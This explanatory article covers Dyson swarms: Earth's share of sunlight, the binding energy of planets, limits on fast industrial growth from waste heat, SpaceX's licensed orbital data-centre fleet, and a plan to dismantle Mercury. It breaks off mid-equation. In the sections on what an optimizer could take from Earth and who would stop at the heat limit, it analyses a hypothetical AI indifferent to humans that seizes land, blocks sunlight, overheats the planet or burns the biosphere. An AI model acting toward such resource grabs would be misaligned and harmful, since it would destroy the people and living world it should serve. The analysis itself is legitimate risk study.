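# Dyson swarms and the dismantling of planets: when Earth's sunlight or matter would be taken

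## Sunlight, Dyson swarms and the energy that holds planets together

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors around a star, enough to catch a large share of its light. Nobody has built one. Most proposals for a swarm around the Sun would get their material by dismantling asteroids, Mercury or, in the most extreme case, Jupiter. Life on Earth depends on a tiny fraction of the Sun's light, and the planet itself is a very large supply of rock and metal. How much sunlight or matter Earth would lose depends on the size of the project, where the collectors sit and what the builder wants. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether a powerful AI with no concern for humans would leave Earth alone because sparing it would mean giving up so little.

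### The Sun's output and Earth's share

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. All of that light passes through an imaginary sphere around the Sun with a radius of one astronomical unit (AU), the average distance from Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres. The sphere has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres, so each square metre gets about 1,360 watts. Satellites measure the same value at the top of the atmosphere, according to NASA Earth Observatory.

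Earth blocks only a small disc of the sphere. With R for Earth's radius (6,371 km) and d for its distance from the Sun,

share = πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

or one part in 2.2 billion. That comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, the insolation of the whole planet. Nearly all the rest misses the other planets too and leaves the solar system.

Even Earth's share of sunlight is enormous by human standards. Smith (2021), in the undergraduate paper *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, puts world energy use in 2019 at 18.5 terawatts, roughly one nine-thousandth of the sunlight Earth intercepts. Perfect collectors in space at Earth's distance from the Sun could supply that from 13,500 square kilometres, a square about 116 km on a side. Civilization at its present size therefore has no use for a Dyson swarm, and the case for building one depends on growth.

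### From a novel to a proposal

The physicist Freeman Dyson credited the idea of a Dyson swarm to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, according to *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020). In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson argued that matter and energy ultimately limit a technical species, and that in a system like ours the limits are roughly the mass of Jupiter and the Sun's entire output. Industry that grows by 1 percent a year expands a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about 10^37 joules, or 800 years of solar output. Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at 2 AU, would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and machinery.

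Dyson wanted to tell astronomers what an old and large civilization might look like from far away, not to predict that humans would become one. His physical estimates hold up well as rough magnitudes. The weak part is his assumption of continued growth. At 1 percent a year, today's energy use would reach the Sun's output in about 3,100 years, but nothing in physics makes a species keep growing for that long. Dyson appealed to "Malthusian pressures", which is a guess about behaviour.

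Dyson's 1960 paper describes a "spherical shell", which many readers pictured as a solid ball with the Sun inside. Dyson replied to letters about this that a solid shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". "Dyson sphere" is now the general term for any structure or swarm that surrounds a star to use its light, including a solid shell.

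### Shells, orbits and hovering collectors

A solid shell around the Sun would fail in two ways, the first of which is drift. A uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, because the nearer part pulls harder but the farther part has more mass, and the two effects cancel exactly. The Sun therefore exerts no net pull on the shell, and nothing pulls the shell back to the center. Once a comet strike or a planet's gravity sets it moving, it can drift until it hits the Sun. Sunlight doesn't push it back either, because Wright shows that the pressure of sunlight cancels for any closed shape. In *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, McInnes (2025) found a stable arrangement, but only for a shell around the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other, and without accounting for the limits of real materials. That arrangement doesn't apply to a shell around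 the Sun, which is always the larger body in the solar system.

The other failure is strength. A shell cannot orbit (even if it spun, its poles would stand still), so the material has to bear its own weight in the Sun's gravity, as a dome does. *Dyson Spheres around White Dwarfs* (2015) approaches this through a small round cap cut from the shell. Let the cap have angular radius θ, thickness t and density ρ, at distance r from a star of mass M. Gravity pulls it inward with a force πθ²GMρt. The surrounding material, under a stress S, pushes it outward with 2πθ²rtS. Setting the two equal gives

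S = GMρ / 2r

The stress does not depend on the shell's thickness, so making the shell thicker would not reduce it. At 1 AU, a material no denser than water would have to withstand about 4 × 10^11 pascals, several hundred times what strong steel can take. Buckling is an even greater problem, because thin shells crumple long before their material gives way. Wright calculates that a shell ten metres thick would need a material about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, a form of carbon and the strongest material known.

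An orbiting swarm has neither problem, because each collector falls freely around the Sun, as a planet does, and carries no load. But its collectors can collide, because a swarm that covers the whole sky needs orbits tilted at every angle, and such orbits cross. Lacki estimates in *Ground to Dust* (2025) that once the orbits have become random, the time before a typical collector hits another can be as short as one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. At 1 AU, that is one year with full coverage and a century with 1 percent coverage. Fragments from each collision then hit more collectors, and the cascade grinds everything to dust. Lacki's later *Dust to Dust* (2026) concludes that an untended full swarm on random orbits would destroy itself immediately. Orderly orbits would delay the collisions, but the planets disturb them, and Jupiter would wreck an untended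 swarm at Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years.

For a swarm with an operator, this means the collectors have to steer constantly. A builder that already steers every collector around all the others could probably also let direct sunlight through to Earth, though it might not choose to. It would do this by keeping a region of the swarm clear or turning the collectors there edge-on.

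Collectors can also hover without orbiting. Sunlight pushes on whatever it strikes, and on a thin enough sheet, called a statite, that push balances the Sun's gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so a sheet that balances at one distance balances at any other. The balance depends on the sheet's areal density, or mass per square metre. Wright gives a figure of about 0.8 grams per square metre for a sheet that absorbs the light. For a perfect mirror the limit is 1.53 grams, according to McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, because reflected light pushes twice as hard. Office paper weighs about 80 grams per square metre. A lone statite drifts away if disturbed, so it needs control, but McInnes finds that a dense cloud of them can hold itself in place. The inner sheets dim the light reaching the outer ones, so the push falls off faster than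 gravity does, and gravity pulls back a sheet that drifts outward.

Areal density also determines how much material a complete swarm needs, since the swarm's mass is its areal density times 4πd². Mirrors at the statite limit, placed at 1 AU, would have a total mass of 4.3 × 10^20 kilograms, less than 1 percent of the Moon's. Collectors of one kilogram per square metre at the same distance would total 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms, most of the mass of Mercury. Dyson's habitable layer at 2 AU would use all of Jupiter. All three designs catch the same sunlight, but the heaviest needs about four million times as much matter as the lightest. Whether collecting the Sun's whole output requires dismantling a planet therefore depends on what the builder wants each square metre to do.

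### What it takes to pull a planet apart

A builder who does want a planet's worth of matter has to lift it away from the planet's own gravity. The least energy that can do this is the gravitational binding energy, and for a planet of uniform density it follows in a few steps. Suppose the work has already stripped a planet of mass M and radius R down to a smaller radius r. What remains has mass

m = M(r/R)³

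The next thin layer has mass

dm = 3Mr² dr / R³

and lifting it clear costs Gm dm / r, where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting for m and dm turns this into 3GM²r⁴ dr / R⁶. Adding up all the layers from the centre (r = 0) to the surface (r = R) gives

E = 3GM² / 5R

The masses below come from the British Astronomical Association's *Sun Moon Planets*, as do the sizes used in the calculation for most of the bodies. The last column is the binding energy divided by the Sun's total output.

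| Body | Mass (kg) | Binding energy (J) | Energy per kg (MJ) | Time at full solar output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 7.35 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 5.4 | 78 minutes |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10^23 | 4.9 × 10^30 | 7.6 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 4.87 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^32 | 32 | 4.7 days |
| Earth | 5.97 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 38 | 6.8 days |
| Jupiter | 1.90 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^36 | 1,090 | 170 years |

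Real planets are denser toward the centre, which somewhat raises the energy needed to take them apart. For Earth, with its iron core, the energy is about 2.5 × 10^32 joules, or seven and a half days of the Sun's output. Dyson's figure of 800 years for Jupiter is nearly five times the value in the table. It includes rearranging the planet as well as taking it apart, and Dyson was working in round powers of ten. *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres* (Carrigan, 2008) likewise gives the energy only as "of the order of" Jupiter's gravitational self-energy.

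The short times in the last column assume that a complete swarm already exists, so the builder can use the Sun's whole output, and that none of it is wasted. At the start, the builder has only the light that falls on the planet. Mercury is small but close to the Sun, where it receives 9,083 watts per square metre, according to a copy of NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheets*. Its disc therefore catches about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, almost exactly as much as Earth's. At that rate Mercury would take some 330,000 years to pull apart, and Earth, on its own sunlight, about 40 million. Carrigan calls this a bootstrap problem because power is scarce at first and rises only as the builder adds collecting surface. Carrigan expected a Jupiter-sized project to last much longer than a thousand years. A proposal to dismantle Mercury in 31 years relies on the same feedback between collecting surface and power, but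 with much faster growth.

Binding energy also excludes the energy needed for digging, refining and manufacture, and for moving material to a different distance from the Sun. Moving a kilogram from Mercury's orbit out to Earth's takes about 700 megajoules, some 130 times the average needed to get a kilogram off Mercury. For this reason, Smith recommends keeping a swarm at roughly the same distance from the Sun as the planet that supplies it. Only a collector light enough to sail on sunlight could avoid using most of the energy needed to move outward. So the choice of planet partly determines where the swarm will sit, and therefore whether the collectors come between Earth and the Sun.

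### Where the energy goes

Anything in sunlight warms up until it radiates heat as fast as it absorbs it. A surface that radiates perfectly gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10^-8. Turned round, this gives the temperature:

T = (flux / σ)^(1/4)

Here the flux is the heat that each square metre of surface must radiate. Sunlight reaches Earth at 1,360 watts per square metre, and clouds, ice and ground reflect about 30 percent of it. Earth absorbs the rest over a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area. Each square metre therefore radiates an average of 1,360 × 0.7 / 4 = 238 watts, and the formula gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. *Astronomical Data* from physics.info lists almost the same value, 254.3 K, and an average surface temperature of 288 K. The surface is warmer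 because the atmosphere absorbs much of the outgoing infrared and sends part of it back down.

Temperature varies with the fourth root of absorbed sunlight, so it responds weakly to changes. If Earth absorbs 1 percent less, the 255 K temperature drops by a quarter of a percent, about 0.6 degrees, before any effects from ice or clouds. Under this simple balance alone, only substantial dimming would make Earth uninhabitable.

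The formula also applies to a swarm. A complete swarm at 1 AU must radiate the Sun's whole output into space, 1,360 watts through each square metre of the sphere, and settles at about 393 K, above the boiling point of water. At 2 AU it settles at 278 K, within Dyson's range of 200 to 300 K.

A swarm must eventually radiate away almost all the energy it collects. Friction and electrical resistance turn the energy that drives a motor or a computer into heat, and the machine overheats unless that heat escapes. Wright allows a few exceptions, such as laser or radio beams sent out of the system and energy converted to mass. Stored energy is also an exception in principle, but over long periods the amount is tiny compared with a star's output. As the table above shows, pulling Earth completely apart, and leaving it apart, would store about one week of the Sun's total output.

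A finished swarm changes sunlight into infrared and hardly reduces the total energy given off. Dyson's search method depended on this. He proposed looking for a dark object about as large as Earth's orbit, glowing at wavelengths near 10 microns. Carrigan searched data from IRAS, a 1983 infrared satellite that could have detected such an object around any of roughly a million Sun-like stars. He found sixteen somewhat interesting sources, but only three stood out, and questions remained about those. For a planet inside or near a swarm, the infrared matters as well as the loss of light, since some of it may reach the planet.

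### What an optimizer could take from Earth

An optimizer is an agent that picks whatever actions best serve its goal. People usually have in mind an AI whose goal gives humans no weight. Such an AI need not dislike anyone. It assesses Earth much as it assesses Mercury, by what the planet could be used for and how hard it would be to extract what it needs.

A builder could take Earth's surface without a swarm or spaceflight, by covering the land with mines, factories and solar panels or by releasing more heat there than living things can survive. It could take Earth's sunlight without making any decision about Earth, because a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would block that light unless the builder deliberately left a gap. It could also take Earth's matter, all 6 × 10^24 kilograms, but dismantling the planet would require at least 2.2 × 10^32 joules. Humans would lose the surface long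 before that work was finished.

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but it holds about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets. An optimizer that wants energy therefore loses almost nothing by letting Earth keep its sunlight, while one that wants rock and metal loses a good deal by leaving the planet whole, unless it can get enough from the giant planets or from star lifting (removing matter from the Sun).

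## Industry on Earth and in Earth orbit before any planet is dismantled

Anyone who wants to build a Dyson swarm has to start with the mines, power stations and factories that already exist, nearly all of them on Earth. The first stage is therefore ordinary industry growing very fast, and it could become deadly to people long before it reached another planet. How soon it could do so depends on how quickly it doubles in size, and on whether it first runs short of materials, land or ways to get rid of heat.

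### Machines that build machines

The world uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and at recent growth rates its use would take several decades to double. Growth is this slow in large part because each new factory needs more workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asked what would happen if AI removed that limit by doing all the cognitive work that humans do and operating robots.

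Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, worked from the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Part of it goes into other products (Ax) and part replaces worn-out equipment (Dx). If the whole economy grows at a rate λ, it also needs new equipment in proportion (λKx). With nothing left over for consumers,

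x = Ax + Dx + λKx

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Using US production methods from 2017, with robots and chips in place of workers, it would double about once a year. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's production costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few machine tools to make them. Binder expects electricity supply to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

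These rates are far higher than ordinary economic growth because an economy of machines could put nearly everything it makes into more machines. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces what has worn out.

The tables are good evidence about what a factory needs today but weaker evidence about an economy a hundred times larger. The estimate also assumes an AI that can run any machine. Binder argues that a few tasks only humans can do would not matter much, because if one task in twenty still needed humans, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, to about 400 terawatts, which is too little to overheat the planet, as the figures below show. Binder replies that somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. If not, growth would stall while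 Earth was still habitable.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates a similar starting speed by a cruder method. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or roughly one year with tireless robots and better management. The note predicts that growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Figures from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

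If growth starts at one doubling a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, which is a middle value, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The total never passes six years, however many doublings it includes. This acceleration has to stop at some point, and at the aggressive end of its range the note's extrapolation gives a doubling time of less than a second. Forethought therefore uses biology to set a limit. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so it puts the shortest doubling time at days or weeks. The comparison is loose, because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a factory has to start from ore.

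### A power supply that repays itself in ten days

Energy payback time gives a firmer ceiling on growth. It is how long a power source must run to produce the energy it took to build. If it is T, an economy that runs on that source cannot grow faster than 1/T, and its doubling time is at least 0.69T. Based on the 2017 tables, an economy powered by today's solar farms has a payback time of about 1.6 years for electricity, counting everything upstream. The payback time is much shorter for every other sector. It is about a month for machine tools and less than three weeks for steel.

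Most of the material in a present-day solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Machines that double every few weeks don't need panels that last that long. Binder estimates that a panel built to last only one year could be a film, closer to agricultural plastic sheeting than to a rooftop panel. It would weigh about 100 grams per square metre, a little more than office paper, and a machine would unroll it over the ground and staple it down. The film would contain two layers of perovskites (crystals that absorb light very strongly), each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. At a sunny site it would deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night.

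The film takes little more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. Adding wiring, 1,000 km of power line, and batteries that store energy by rusting and un-rusting iron raises this to 10.4 days.

That figure leaves out the smelters and workshops, which also take energy to build. Suppose a step in production adds t days to the payback time, and the machine that performs it must run for b days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. In a fast-growing economy the average machine is young, with an age of only 1/λ, so it has had little output over which to spread its own cost. The step really costs t(1 + bλ). Adding up all the steps gives a payback time of T₀ + Bλ, where T₀ is the 10.4 days and B, the sum of every t times its b, is 154 days squared. Growth can be no faster than one over the payback time, so

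λ(T₀ + Bλ) = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. The doubling time rises to 16 days after allowing for the time that materials spend in processing and factories spend under construction. Designs with shorter power lines or no batteries have doubling times of 9 to 23 days, and transport delays widen the range to between ten days and a month. With today's kinds of factory, the doubling time would be 32 days.

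These figures give a maximum growth rate for the energy sector only. Perovskite cells of this type are not in large-scale production, and the battery's catalyst has run for hundreds of hours but would need to last a year. Anthropic's AI model Claude supplied the weights and construction times of the factories, so those are informed guesses. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, so their production could easily grow more slowly. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than twenty for energy to limit the economy to one doubling a year.

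### Enough metal, then enough land

A power system that doubles every two weeks soon becomes very large. The table gives the material this design would need, in millions of tonnes. Reserves are what miners could extract profitably today, and resources include known deposits that might become worth mining.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
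| Iron | 495 | 2,750 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,740 | 22,300 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,270 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,550 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Zinc | 0.4 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
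| Tin | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | no figure |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | no figure |

Demand for caesium and iodine exceeds reserves first, at 60 to 70 terawatts. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, and a different perovskite could avoid the need for caesium. Copper is harder to replace. Demand for it exceeds reserves at about 1,100 terawatts and all known resources at about 1,700, when panels cover less than a third of the land. By then the builder would have to mine much poorer rock or switch to aluminium, which conducts less well but is very common. Both options take energy, but the copper shortage doesn't look like an absolute limit.

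Solar power on land could grow only until panels covered all 149 million square kilometres of it. At 40 watts per square metre, they would supply 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what the world uses now. Reaching that would take a little over eight doublings, or about eight years at Binder's rate of one doubling a year and four and a half months at one doubling every 16 days. Unless somebody set land aside, farms and forests would be gone before then, and so would the people who depend on them.

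### How much heat Earth can take

A builder would need far less land if it used fusion reactors or collected sunlight in space and beamed the power down. Both methods add energy that Earth would not otherwise have absorbed, and almost all of it ends up as waste heat at the surface.

Waste heat equal to 1 percent of insolation would be 1.7 × 10^15 watts, or 3.4 watts per square metre over the whole planet, on top of the 238 that Earth already has to radiate. The fourth-root rule gives a warming of 0.9 degrees. (It would be 0.7 if Earth reflected no sunlight.) But the rule leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre of heating, and climate scientists expect that to cause about 3 degrees of warming in the long run. In the same proportion, the waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about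 2.6 degrees.

People could survive that, but not extreme heat and humidity together, because a body that cannot cool itself by sweating overheats within hours, even in the shade. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that 11 or 12 degrees of global warming would bring such conditions, at least at times, to the places where most people now live. Still more heat would evaporate the oceans, because a warm, wet atmosphere can radiate only about 280 watts per square metre to space, and the surface keeps heating if it has to get rid of more than that.

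| Result | Added heat (W) | Per square metre | Doublings from 20 TW | At one doubling a year | At 1 percent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of insolation | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3.4 W | 6.4 | 6 years | 450 years |
| 12 degrees of warming | 8 × 10^15 | 16 W | 8.6 | 9 years | 600 years |
| Oceans start to evaporate away | 2.1 × 10^16 | 42 W | 10.1 | 10 years | 700 years |

The second row assumes that warming stays proportional to heat, which is doubtful so far from the present climate. This hardly affects the timing, since an error of a factor of two moves the date by only one doubling time. Only about two doublings separate a hot but familiar climate from a fatal one. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, because so much water heats slowly, but an industry that doubled every year would soon release enough heat to warm them anyway.

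*Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, models the same process for Earth-like planets in general. In the model, a species' energy use grows exponentially, and the rising surface temperature damages the biosphere and eventually leads to the loss of liquid water. If energy use grows about 1 percent a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth. This is consistent with the last column of the table, which counts from today's 20 terawatts. Balbi and Lingam reach the same conclusion whether the energy comes from the planet, as nuclear power does, or from its star.

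Using sunlight that would have missed Earth adds heat to the planet. Panels on the ground generally add less, because the ground was already absorbing most of the light that falls on them. The amount depends on how much darker the panels are than the ground they cover. Suppose a panel reflects 10 percent of the light and the land beneath it used to reflect 20 percent. Under average sunshine of 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel adds 20 watts of heat and supplies 40 watts of electricity. The same panel would add almost no heat in place of a dark forest, but in a bright desert it would add more heat than it supplied electricity. If panels covered all land, and that land had reflected 20 percent of the light, they would add about 3 × 10^15 watts of heat, half as much as fusion plants of the same output would release. A solar-powered industry would therefore take people's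 land before it made the climate unbearable, whereas a fusion-powered one could make the land too hot to survive on without occupying it.

Forethought's estimate of how many robots Earth could support runs into the same limits. It assumes the robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 10^16 watts, which is enough for a hundred trillion robots that each use as much power as a human body. Solar panels covering all of Earth's land could not supply that much power. If the power came from fusion instead, the waste heat would warm the planet by more than 12 degrees.

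### Who would stop at the heat limit?

The heat limit would push industry into space if the people in charge wanted to keep living on Earth. At one doubling a year, waste heat would become a serious climate problem in its own right in about six years, and they would then have to put any further growth somewhere else.

An optimizer with no concern for humans has no reason to stop there. Its own limit is the temperature at which machines become too difficult to cool. If they can work on a surface at 100 °C, and the optimizer has removed the water vapour that would trap heat, each square metre could radiate about 1,100 watts. That would leave room for 4 × 10^17 watts of industry on Earth, some 250 times the amount that equals 1 percent of insolation, or eight more doublings. This is about a billionth of solar output, which is tiny by the standards of a Dyson swarm, but it is a great deal of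 power while every factory is still on Earth.

Moving into space would not necessarily protect Earth either, because a builder can expand in both places. Factories in orbit do not make factories on the ground less useful, and a builder indifferent to humans would keep adding both for as long as each new factory produced more than it used. Whether such a builder might spare Earth anyway, because it would give up so little by doing so, is a separate dispute. No physical limit would force it to stop before Earth became too hot for humans.

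Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI, has given another reason to expect haste to be dangerous. The biosphere stores energy, which animals get by eating plants or other animals, and an AI that burned the biosphere for energy could achieve its other goals sooner.

Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon, nearly all of it on land, and burning them would release about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. That makes 1.8 × 10^22 joules, or 120 megajoules per square metre of land. Sunlight at 200 watts per square metre delivers 17 megajoules a day, so the plants on an average square metre of land store about as much energy as that land receives from the Sun in a week. All human bodies together contain about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in 14 seconds.

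The energy stored in plants equals only about a week of sunlight, but it would be useful to a builder that has no panels yet. Those 1.8 × 10^22 joules would run today's world for 28 years. One square metre of Binder's system, with its batteries and long power lines, takes about 36 megajoules to build, so the plants on an average plot hold enough energy to build the panels that replace them three times over. Soares's argument is strongest if energy is the builder's only constraint. Burning the plants would then let it go straight from 20 terawatts to panels on all land, saving the four and a half months that eight doublings take. In practice it would save much less time, since the factories have to multiply as well.

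Soares is right that a builder in a hurry could use the energy in living things, but that is a weak reason to expect it to target them in particular. Coal, oil and gas reserves hold more than twice as much carbon as living things do, in a drier and more concentrated form, and total fossil resources hold at least sixteen times as much. Forests are more at risk of being cleared for the land under them than for their energy.

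### A million satellites

Companies already plan to move some industry into orbit, though not because of waste heat. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The order, DA 26-1273, places the system, called Starmind, at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). SpaceX's stated reason is the difficulty of finding enough electricity on Earth. Computing suits orbit because its results weigh nothing and can be sent down by laser, while the heat stays in space.

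SpaceX has described the project in much grander terms, as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The FCC (2026) quoted this description in the public notice it issued in February, when it accepted the application for review. On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale of energy use, a type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, as a complete Dyson swarm would.

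The first satellite design, AI1, can power 150 kilowatts of computing at its peak and 120 on average, according to SpaceX's *Starmind* page. A million of these satellites would average 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average US electricity use and 0.6 percent of world energy use. Even at peak power, the fleet would have to double 51 times to match the Sun's power output.

The fleet would also cast little shade. Each satellite has a 150-kilowatt solar array that yields 250 watts per square metre, according to company specifications reposted in the forum thread *SpaceX AI Constellation*. Each array therefore covers 600 square metres, and the fleet's arrays cover 600 square kilometres. Earth's disc covers 127 million square kilometres, so if every panel were directly between Earth and the Sun and facing the Sun, the fleet would block one part in 210,000 of Earth's sunlight.

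The real figure would be lower still, because most of the satellites' shadows would miss Earth. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) describes a dawn-dusk orbit, which keeps a satellite above the line between day and night. Seen from the Sun, satellites in this orbit circle near the rim of Earth's disc. Blocking 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would take about two billion satellites of this size, all of them between Earth and the Sun. They would generate about 320 terawatts, sixteen times what the world uses now.

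SpaceX may never launch close to the million satellites the FCC approved. It must have one in orbit by November 2033. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) gives later milestones of 10 percent by 2035 and half by November 2038, and Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, puts the deadline for the full constellation at November 2040. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for orbits below 600 km, but SpaceX plans to put nearly all the satellites higher. The FCC also declined to review the environmental effects.

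Canales, who expects a pilot fleet at most, used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence, but the launch figures support the same conclusion. SpaceX advertises 70 kilowatts per tonne, so each satellite should weigh about two tonnes and the full fleet about two million tonnes. If each flight of Starship, the company's largest rocket, carried 100 tonnes, launching the fleet would take some 21,000 flights. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 flights a year, and at that rate the launches would take almost 150 years. To finish sooner, SpaceX would need permission for far more flights and a rocket that can make them, and Starship has reached orbit only twice.

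Launch fuel also adds to the energy payback time. Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane per flight, or about 500 megajoules per kilogram of cargo. At 70 watts per kilogram, an AI1 satellite would take nearly three months in orbit to generate that much energy, compared with an energy payback time of about ten days for Binder's entire ground system. Most of the satellite's weight is equipment other than solar cells. If the 100-gram film worked in space, where sunlight is stronger and continuous, it would generate as much energy as its launch used in about two days. A builder that can make equipment that light has little reason to wait until Earth is full before expanding into orbit. A builder that needs heavy machinery in orbit would do better to get its material from space, for example by launching panels from the Moon.

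## Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

The best-known plan for building a swarm from material in space uses up all of Mercury. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that automated machines could take the planet apart in 31 years and 85 days, turning it into a Dyson swarm as they went.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, proposed using the swarm's power to launch probes to other galaxies. They called their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and what future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when anyone will build it.

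Armstrong and Sandberg's account of the dismantling drew on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, who estimated it would take 11 days. In *SPACE*, a message to an email list, Bradbury (1999) described a growing array of solar collectors that would beam power back to Mercury, where electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers would throw selected material into space. Finishing in 11 days would require nanotechnology that could double its own mass very quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg kept the scheme but assumed much slower machines.

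### Why Mercury

Mercury's gravity is weak, and it has no real atmosphere to slow down a launch. The planet is also so close to the Sun that a complete swarm at its distance needs only 1/6.7 of the area it would need at Earth's. Armstrong and Sandberg put the swarm at roughly Mercury's own distance, 5.79 × 10^10 metres from the Sun, where a full sphere has an area of 4.21 × 10^22 square metres. They describe the planet as about 70 percent metal and 30 percent silicate rock, and assume that half its mass could become reflecting surface. Spread over the sphere, that half has an areal density of

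0.5 × 3.3022 × 10^23 kg / 4.21 × 10^22 m² = 3.92 kg/m²

Mercury could supply 3.92 kilograms of iron per square metre of collector, enough for a sheet half a millimetre thick. This is far more than a mirror needs. They think a more likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, on a frame of stiffer struts, that would focus sunlight onto heat engines. An iron film that thin weighs only 8 grams per square metre, so a working collector might need much less material than Mercury could supply.

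### Five assumptions and a feedback loop

The plan rests on five assumptions:

1. A third of the sunlight that strikes the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power, after all the losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the power lifts material into space. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and reprocessing material, or is simply wasted.
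4. It takes five years to turn mined rock into a collector in its final orbit.
5. Half the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Lifting a kilogram clear of Mercury's surface takes about 9 megajoules. A square metre of collector at Mercury's average distance from the Sun intercepts about 9,080 watts and delivers 3,030 to the planet. The launchers get 303 of those watts, enough to lift about 1,060 kilograms in a year. The usable half of that material makes 135 square metres of new collector. In 2.7 days, a collector therefore delivers enough energy to lift the material for its own replacement. In the plan's early decades, the five-year wait limits growth more than the energy supply does.

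Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reported an objection from the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, who calculated that it would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling the planet. Recovering Mercury's binding energy over 174 years takes only 3 × 10^20 watts, just under a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm with the plan's efficiencies would recover all the energy the project used, including the nine-tenths that does not go into lifting material, in less than two days. No one has to supply that energy in advance, because the early collectors power the lifting of the later ones.

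A small model shows how the total time depends on the wait. Let A(t) be the area of working collectors at time t, let g be 135 per year, and let τ be the wait between mining the rock and switching on the collector. New collectors start work at a rate that depends on how much area was working one wait earlier:

dA/dt = g × A(t − τ)

With a wait of five years, the first square kilometre works alone until year 5. The swarm covers about 680 square kilometres by year 10, 230,000 by year 15, 52 million by year 20 and 1.3 trillion by year 30. After the first few cycles the growth is close to a smooth exponential, and its rate λ satisfies

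λ = g e^(−λτ)

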